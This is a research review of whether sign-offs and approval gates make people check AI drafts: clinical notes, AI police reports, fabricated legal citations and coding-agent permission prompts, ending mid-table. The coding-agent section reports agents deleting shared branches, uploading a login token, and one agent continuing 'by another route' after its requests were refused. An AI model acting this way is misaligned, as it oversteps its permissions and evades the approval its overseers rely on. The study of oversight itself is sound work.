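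Draft messages can omit a question the doctor ought to ask. In a case from the Dartmouth study, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small AI models without special instructions did so in only 2%. Larger or newer models may ask more often, but when a draft omits a question, a doctor who checks only whether its statements are true would not notice.

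There is less evidence than one might expect that omissions are harder to catch than factual errors. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's study caught the two about equally often, roughly a quarter to a third of the time. The study included only four errors, so this comparison is weak evidence. The physicians could also read the signs of a blood clot in the patient's message, whereas a doctor reviewing a note at the end of a clinic may have only their memory of a conversation several patients ago.

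AI reviewers clearly have more trouble with omissions than with added or altered facts. Fox and colleagues removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had an AI model score the flawed and correct versions against the transcript. Across eight ways of setting up the task, the model ranked the correct version higher 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact. For omissions, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

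The results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Automated checks like this could help a doctor, but the more sensitive of the two methods that worked this way still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it also flagged 6.2% of correct notes.

Fox and colleagues think the open question "is anything missing?" gives the AI nothing specific to check. The same could be true of people. A checkbox stating that the clinician has reviewed the note is even vaguer, because it doesn't mention missing information.

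Clinicians fill in some of what AI drafts leave out. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, they added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. A clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described reviewing every note and correcting "mistakes, missing details, or dates". Some of the added words may have recorded things nobody said aloud, such as the doctor's reasoning. Neither source can show how many omissions the clinicians overlooked.

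### Dictated notes before generative AI

Older evidence suggests that review can remove most of the serious errors from a dictated note. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% cited earlier for speech-recognition software probably comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). That study also involved professional transcriptionists, so much of the improvement may be due to them rather than to the doctors who signed the notes.

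A transcriptionist's job is to compare a recording with the text, and they can replay any passage that seems wrong. Their task is also narrower than reviewing an AI note, because dictation software tries to reproduce every word and any missing sentence is an error. An AI scribe has to leave out most of the conversation, so the reviewer must judge whether it left out the right parts.

A doctor who doubts a detail in an AI-drafted note, such as a dose, may not have a recording to check it against. Capio's scribe, for example, processes the consultation as it happens and does not store the audio, to protect patients' privacy.

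## Does having to sign for an AI draft make police officers and lawyers check it?

In theory, an attestation makes people check a draft before they sign it because they may be held responsible for its mistakes. This only works if signers expect that someone could find an error, trace it to them and penalise them for it, and if they have that in mind while reading the draft.

Police officers and lawyers are a good test of the theory that people check work more carefully when they must answer for it, because both already answer for what they sign. A defence lawyer can question an officer about a report in court, and a judge can fine a lawyer for citing a case that doesn't exist. The clearest evidence on the theory comes from laboratory experiments on accountability. These apply to attestations only by analogy, because the participants expected to explain their decisions but did not sign for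 an AI draft.

### Experiments on accountability

Skitka's *Automation* describes how readily people follow a computer when nobody holds them to account. In the study, 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right.

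The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. They thought the aid was wrong more often than it was, guessing that its advice was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability reduces such errors. According to *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), it did when people had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They checked the computer's recommendations more and made better decisions. Both kinds of accountability concerned how well people did the task, so the result may not apply to a police department that mainly holds officers accountable for how quickly they finish their reports.

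In a related flight experiment, which Kupfer and colleagues also summarise, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who only got a prompt to verify. A review checkbox is much more like the prompt than the training.

Making people accountable had less effect on professional pilots than on students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it did not significantly affect the pilots' performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

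### Telling people that they are responsible

An experiment by Kupfer and colleagues comes closer to a modern attestation. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs in turn, with a dashboard that appeared to use AI. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognise. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the overall scores.

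The researchers randomly assigned participants to three sets of instructions. One group learned only how the dashboard worked. The second also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. The third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

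| Instructions | Agreement with "I checked because I felt responsible" (1 to 5) | Detail pages opened, first job | Detail pages opened, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.64 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| Warning about errors | 2.70 | 15.2 | 14.8 |
| Responsibility | 3.50 | 10.5 | 9.9 |

(The wording of the statement in the table is a paraphrase.)

People in the responsibility group were more likely to report that a sense of responsibility had made them check. But according to the logs, they did not check significantly more than the basic group. A signed statement that someone reviewed a draft carefully could be sincere and still be weak evidence of how much they checked.

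The warning about errors worked better, but only on some measures. It led people to open significantly more detail pages for the first job and to spend more time on the deepest level of the dashboard for the second. Neither set of extra instructions significantly improved people's choices. Every group averaged more than four correct picks out of five.

The experiment could have missed a real benefit of responsibility. For the first job, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detail pages between the responsibility and basic groups ran from about four fewer to eight more. The researchers also excluded four people who finished both tasks unusually fast, and these may have been the people who most needed an accountability message.

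Timing and audience may matter too. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review that found accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. An attestation normally appears at the end, after the signer has read or skipped the draft. Regular users will know to expect it, but by then it may have become routine. Wilkins also notes that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last.

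Wilkins also notes that earlier automation studies had a researcher in the room as an authority figure. He therefore had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with a computer partner and no researcher in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the rest were told that nobody was collecting data. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León and colleagues, 2021) apparently describes the same experiment, and reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more and took more time. This suggests that accountability can change behaviour without a supervisor watching, but the game measured cooperation, not whether people caught a computer's mistakes.

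### How an officer signs for a Draft One report

Draft One is a program that writes police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. The officer stops recording, and the system uploads and transcribes the audio. The officer can request a draft five minutes later.
2. The officer selects the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length.
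3. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
4. The officer looks at a preview of the draft, then inserts it into the report or discards it.
5. The officer edits the text, with the recording and transcript available alongside. Where the audio lacked a necessary fact, the draft may contain a bracketed blank marked "INSERT". The software will not accept a report that still contains one.
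6. The officer types their name under a statement, then copies the text into another records system or submits the report to a supervisor.

Axon's sample statement, which agencies can change, is an attestation and therefore a soft stop. In it, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, declares that they reviewed the report in detail, and adds, "If needed, I am willing to testify to the accuracy of this report."

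The process has some advantages over the clinical gates described earlier. An officer who doubts a sentence can replay the recording, which a doctor using Capio's scribe cannot do. The bracketed blanks also show where the draft is missing information. But the software can only check that a blank is gone, and an officer can delete it without supplying the missing fact.

An officer who signs the sample statement confirms that the report matches their recollection, not that it matches the recording. An officer who reads a fluent draft before writing anything may start to remember the incident as the draft describes it. Draft One also works from what people said, so it leaves out anything the officer saw but nobody mentioned, and the officer has to notice what is missing.

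Officers can also use some of the text without signing. Axon's evidence system lets them copy short passages, up to half of the draft in total, before prompting them for a name.

### Planted errors and compulsory edits

Axon offers agencies two stricter safeguards, both optional. One inserts obvious errors into the draft after the officer has accepted the preview. The officer can't copy or submit the report until they have removed the errors. The other requires officers to change a minimum amount of text. Some agencies only recommend the minimum, so their officers see a pop-up about it but can still submit the report.

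According to Axon's guide, "some organizations" use these safeguards, so an officer who signs a Draft One report may not have faced either of them.

Planted errors are a better safeguard than a signature alone, because an officer who never looks at the text can't remove them and sign. But the software can only check for the errors it planted, and Axon describes these as obvious. An officer could skim for the absurd sentence, delete it and sign without comparing anything else with the recording. The software would not stop an officer who missed a false but believable statement about what a suspect did.

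Officers can satisfy the minimum edit, like any forced edit, by rewording a few correct sentences. It therefore ensures that they revise the draft but not that they read it, although Axon says it ensures both.

Officers have also been able to bypass these safeguards, which are meant to stop them submitting AI reports unread. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, found that Axon had told a Colorado police department about a bug that had allowed this on at least three occasions.

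### The missing drafts

EFF's main finding was that Draft One did not keep its drafts. An officer who used another company's records system pasted the finished text into it, and the original draft disappeared when they closed the window. The audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed, so nobody could calculate how often officers signed a draft unaltered or how many errors they caught.

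Some agencies could not list the reports that officers had written with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a disclosure in each report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

At a public discussion of Draft One, a senior product manager at Axon had said that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for prosecutors and Axon's customers. Another Axon executive argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report begins with text that a company's software generated, so the AI draft and the officer's edited version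 should count as separate records.

EFF's argument is stronger if the aim is to find out whether officers check the drafts. The AI's first draft shows which errors the officer had the chance to catch, unlike an officer's own rough versions, which show how one person's account developed.

The finding may be out of date. Axon's May 2026 guide lists a retention report for original AI-generated drafts, which suggests that at least some agencies can now keep them.

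Without the drafts, it is also hard to document errors that got past a signature, because a mistake in a signed report could have come from the AI or from the officer. People noticed the best-known Draft One error. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) retells a local news story from Heber City, Utah, where a body camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and the draft described the officer turning into a frog.

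The account does not show that anyone signed that report, and an error so absurd is a poor test of review. SmarterArticles contrasts it with a draft that says a suspect reached into his waistband when he only reached towards it. That wording could help justify a shooting, and a tired officer might miss the error.

### The pressure to finish quickly

Police departments buy Draft One to save time, just as clinics buy AI scribes. According to Techdirt, a technology news site, Axon's chief executive has said that the product could free up 25% of an officer's time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep it after a three-month trial. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that it did not save time there. Careful checking could be one reason.

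How carefully officers check a draft also depends on whether they expect to be challenged on it. Kate Chatfield, who heads the California Public Defenders Association, said in a California Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so an officer who promises to testify about a report will rarely have to.

In systems that send the report to a supervisor, the supervisor may catch the error. But supervisors usually weren't at the scene, and the flight experiment with two-person crews is a reason not to expect much from a second reviewer.

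Some prosecutors don't consider the officer's signature enough. EFF quotes a memo in which prosecutors in King County, Washington (which includes Seattle) refuse all police narratives written with AI help. More recent warnings are milder. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of departments using AI for reports and a prosecutor urging caution. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November 2026 on an email that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had sent to police agencies about disclosing AI use.

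### California's law on AI-written police reports

California's SB 524 requires police officers to sign AI-drafted reports. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to an official summary by California Courts. It applies to software that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, as the law firm Aleshire & Wynder explains in *SB 524*.

*California SB 524*, as recorded in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, requires police agencies to have a policy that every report written wholly or partly by AI says so and names the AI program. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts "are true and correct". This is a stronger promise than Axon's sample statement, which refers to the officer's recollection.

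The law doesn't define what counts as a review or set aside time for one, and it has no penalty of its own for signing without checking. Utah's SB 180 similarly requires a disclaimer and makes officers certify that they checked the report for accuracy, according to EFF.

California goes further by making agencies keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. When the governor signed the law, EFF pointed out that Draft One did not keep the required records, so Axon would have to change it or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

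These records could eventually be more useful than the signature. A researcher with access to them could compare a sample of first drafts with the footage, list the errors, and count how many remain in the signed reports. This would show what share of errors officers catch in real police work, but not whether signing affects that share, because every officer in California now has to sign.

If a sentence matched nothing in the footage, the evidence would not show whether the AI invented it or the officer supplied it. According to Axon's guide, the system does not store the details an officer types or dictates before generating the draft.

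### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Lawyers signed their court filings long before generative AI. In American federal courts, Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for what the document says. Citations are also easier to check than police reports, since the lawyer only has to look up the case, and the other side has a strong reason to look it up too. If signing ensures careful review in any setting, it should do so in court filings.

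Having to sign for an AI draft has not stopped lawyers from filing citations that AI invented. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities for that case.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains this public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. The table shows how it has grown, using the database's total and figures from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) and Vaquill (2026), a legal data company.

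| Date | Decisions worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| Late December 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries as of October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to mid-October.

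Each of these cases is evidence that requiring a signature is not enough to make someone check a draft. Sometimes two people in the same case missed the same kind of error. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI-generated material in *Payne v. State*, which the Georgia Supreme Court decided in May 2026. The court threw out the trial judge's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

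### Why the rising count doesn't show that signatures fail

The count would rise even with more careful checking if lawyers' use of AI grew faster. Suppose, for illustration, that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and the lawyers catch 90% of these. They would file 50 bad documents. If the number of AI-assisted documents then grew to 100,000 and lawyers caught 95% of the bad drafts, they would file 250 bad documents, five times as many, even though each bad draft would be half as likely to get through.

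Nobody knows how many filings use AI, so we can't turn the database into an error rate. The database also counts only decisions in which a court discussed the problem, so it misses other fake citations that lawyers file. Judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for fake citations, and Charlotin now offers an automated reference checker. Better detection by courts would raise the count without any change in how lawyers work.

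For the same reasons, we can't tell from the figures whether signatures work. We would need to know how often lawyers would file invented cases if they did not have to sign.

The penalties may also be too small or too unlikely to make much difference. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and a payment of more than a dollar in 158. The median payment was $3,000, although the largest was more than $110,000. Some entries record only a warning.

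Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds an error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit mistakes quickly than to check every citation before filing.

### Certificates about AI

Some judges have responded by requiring a separate certificate about the use of AI or the checking of citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one set of American court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Other courts consider an extra promise unnecessary. Vaquill reports that the federal Fifth Circuit considered a certificate rule for all its cases and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certificate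 requirement on one law firm that it had sanctioned.

We can't tell from the database's growth whether certificates reduce invented citations. The database doesn't record whether the court required a certificate, and courts that require them may be those that have already had trouble with invented citations or look hardest for them. A fair test would compare the share of filings with invented cases in similar courts with and without the requirement, preferably before and after it took effect.

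In theory, a certificate could help by reminding lawyers that they are responsible for the document or by warning them about a particular error. Rule 11 already makes them responsible, and responsibility had little effect on the people in Kupfer's experiment. The warning in that experiment did increase some kinds of checking, so a certificate that mentions invented cases seems more promising than a general statement that the lawyer has reviewed the document.

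The warning may matter most to lawyers who assume that specialist software is safe. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study that found legal research tools designed to draw on real sources still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using such a tool from Westlaw, a major legal publisher, and the court said using a trusted supplier doesn't remove the risk.

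Software could check whether a cited case exists without relying on anyone's signature. A court's filing system could reject a document that cites a case missing from a legal database, much as the Cleveland Clinic's software blocked duplicate tests. But Charlotin's database also includes real cases that lawyers misrepresented. To catch those, someone has to read the case and compare it with the filing's argument.

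## What happens when a coding agent asks for approval at every step?

Police officers and lawyers sign for a finished document, while a programmer working with a coding agent may have to pass a review gate dozens of times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software project largely by itself, reading files, editing code and running commands on the programmer's computer. With approval at every step, the software displays each command the agent proposes and runs it only if the programmer approves. The gate is a soft stop, since the programmer can pass it without anyone else's involvement.

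An approved command takes effect immediately and may leave no trace in the code. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, lists incidents from its own log in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Agents deleted branches of code on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

The effect of an approval prompt is easier to measure than the effect of a checkbox on a draft. Without the prompt, the command would run, so the prompt's benefit is roughly the share of dangerous commands that people refuse. A doctor can correct a draft before sending it even without a checkbox, so the results apply to messages and notes only by analogy.

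### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large controlled study of these prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

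Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had built an automated check to replace the prompts, and it blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed.

Ordinary Claude Code users refuse about 3% of all permission prompts. Testers late in a session refused a clearly dangerous command barely more often than that, although the two groups were doing different work.

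Habituation could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the length of the sessions or when the command appeared, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

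The testers had little to lose, since a command that wipes a disk is less alarming on a machine set up for someone else's experiment than on one that holds a year of your own work. They may also have known too little about the project to judge which commands belonged in it. Their programming experience is unclear, since the article's text calls them "paid professional testers" while a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison calls them "paid developers". But they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual.

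Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the article announcing that the automated check would become the default for most of its subscription plans. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often testers refused safe ones. I would be surprised if fuller reporting raised the 13.6% figure above half, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number.

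### Independent tests with more frequent danger

Three independent tests from 2026 found fewer misses. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from the software site scalex.dev, analyses 409,000 decisions from the site's browser game, in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Some of its actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked volunteers to judge office tasks, some of which broke the user's instructions.

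| Test | People who approved each action | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 39% | 40.3% |
| scalex.dev | Players in over 40,000 games | About 34% | About 34% |

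The tests differ too much for a strict comparison. In Yan's test, for instance, 88% of people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%.

Still, two differences probably explain much of the gap. In the three independent tests, bad requests were common and judging requests was the participants' main job. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many good ones while trying to get coding done, which is much closer to a programmer's working day.

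The game also suggests that people can recognise an obviously destructive command when they are looking for one, since players missed only 11.7% of these. They did worse with commands that looked ordinary. The one they missed most often, "npm run analyze", runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Players could see in the game's history log, just above the prompt, that the script would send data to an outside server, but they approved it 64.7% of the time. They also blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step.

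Hossain and colleagues tested whether a more informative prompt helps. People approved 55.0% of the bad requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43.3% when it added the exact details, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the prompt organised the same facts around what the action would do.

All four groups had to approve or deny each request, but they differed in what they could see. The median decision time rose from 16.3 seconds with the plainest prompt to 33.2 seconds with the best, and people with the better prompts approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. Each group had only 20 people, and the gap between the last two designs could be due to chance.

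### Approval rates and standing rules

In everyday use, people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to an earlier Anthropic article, and 97% according to one from August 2026. Neither article explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the rise may reflect different users or better agents. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them.

Programmers' own accounts are more direct evidence of click-through. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds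 I have to click something".

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

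Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents.

Many programmers avoid approval prompts by writing rules that let certain commands run without one. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed, for example, any command beginning with "python", which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed entirely.

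The security company UpGuard, which collected 18,470 Claude settings files from public code repositories, points out that an approval rule must cover similar commands as well as identical ones to save any clicks. The software may therefore offer to allow a command with any arguments, so a programmer who wanted to run one script ends up permitting every script.

Approval prompts give people a reason to let actions through automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

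People who switch off approval prompts can still oversee the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that they stop checking each step and intervene when something goes wrong. Intervening at that point works for a bad design decision, but it may be too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

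### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users are evidently willing to say no, since they reject 39% of these plans, according to Anthropic, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

Plans are rarer than commands, so repetition dulls reviewers' attention less. They are also easier to read. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that plans most often set out the steps, the files involved and how to test the result. A request to approve a command may be one line of code with no context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, identifies that kind of request as the least informative and most common.

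Users are also more likely to have a view about a plan than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people made 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A programmer who wants a login page knows whether the plan describes the right one, but may have no opinion about which command should install a software package.

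Rejecting a plan also achieves more than refusing individual requests. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, but the agent then stopped asking and continued by another route. Rejecting the plan would have ruled out the whole approach.

However, the 39% isn't the rate at which people catch errors, because many rejections may express a preference. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes another coding agent whose plan screen offers only "revise" and "approve", so someone who likes the plan but wants one more test has to choose "revise". If Claude Code's figure includes requests like this, it is weak evidence of how many serious errors people notice.

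Programmers' reasons for interrupting an agent suggest the same. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. To find out how well people check plans, researchers would have to plant errors in the plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

Even a carefully checked plan can lead to a dangerous command. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. A plan that read "delete old branches" would have looked like what the user wanted.

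### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers may approve commands quickly because they expect to review the code later, but that review has limits too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which proposed code changes co-written by AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and were merged faster. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

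*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They did so about equally often whether the agent wrote all the code or only some of it.

Security flaws were still much more common when the agent wrote nearly everything. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in that code, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent objections clearly didn't equalise the rates. A developer can object repeatedly to a page's layout without noticing that the page exposes the database.

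## Which kinds of friction make people examine AI output in experiments?

A cognitive forcing function makes people do some of their thinking about a draft on the spot, for example by having them write their own answer before they see the AI's, whereas a checkbox only requires them to state that they have thought about it. Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

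For patient messages, a forcing function might require the doctor to type one line of advice before seeing the draft. The San Diego doctor with the elbow case might have typed "examine first, x-ray unlikely to help", and the draft's suggestion of an x-ray would then have stood out. A doctor could still type nonsense, but an honest line, unlike a ticked box, gives them something to compare the draft with.

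Most of the evidence comes from online experiments with paid participants. Many vary the review step and include known AI mistakes, so they test more directly than hospital records how that step affects whether people catch mistakes. The tasks are very different from clinical work, though, and the results apply to doctors, police officers and lawyers only by analogy.

### Swapping ingredients in a meal

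Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI made suggestions, and in a quarter of the scored questions it named the wrong ingredient to remove.

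Each participant used two of the study's designs, chosen at random. Some answered without AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs were forcing functions:

- People answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
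- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said the AI was processing the image.

The table shows what people did when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

| Design | Followed the AI | Made a different mistake | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI advice | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 48% | 26% | 27% |
| No AI | – | – | 49% |

The forcing functions tripled the share of correct choices, but nearly half of people still followed the AI's wrong advice. People without AI did best on these questions.

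Across all the questions, people picked the right ingredient about equally often with forcing functions (57%) and ordinary AI advice (56%), and less often without AI (42%). If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but made no difference overall, it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% with ordinary advice. A gate on AI drafts could do similar harm if it led doctors to change correct advice.

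The benefit was also smaller on the complete task, which required people to choose both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. Forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. The share of people who followed the AI's whole suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, and this drop was not statistically significant.

### Did people dislike the designs that helped?

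Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance. The trade-off is less clear in their detailed results. People found the forcing functions more complex than ordinary advice but did not like or trust them significantly less, and the three forcing functions got similar ratings.

The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and were less keen to use it often. The extra effort may have annoyed them, but repeatedly catching the AI's mistakes would also be a good reason to trust it less.

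Some dislike of the gates would be unsurprising. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. A hospital that judged its gates by user satisfaction might therefore remove effective ones.

Forcing functions may also help some reviewers more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high. The rise from 3% to 6% among low scorers could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at the easier task of spotting the right ingredient to remove.

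### Thinking or merely waiting

Only one of the three forcing functions required people to produce their own answer. Those who had to wait 30 seconds could have spent the time thinking about the meal or looking at their phones. The three designs' results didn't differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether the thinking or the pause produced them.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They asked 398 people to write a short essay about the four-day working week, using four summaries of evidence. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start. Two other groups began with a chatbot that coached them but wouldn't write the text, and they could unlock a version that would.

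In the engagement group, the writing version unlocked once an AI classifier judged that the essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. In the delay group, it unlocked after the same wait as for a matched person in the engagement group, whatever the writer had done by then.

Everyone then worked without AI help to judge eight AI-written passages about the same evidence. Four contained a planted flaw, either a misstatement of the evidence or a conclusion that the evidence didn't support.

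| Group | Minutes writing | Minutes judging passages | Flaws both found and correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 38.3% |
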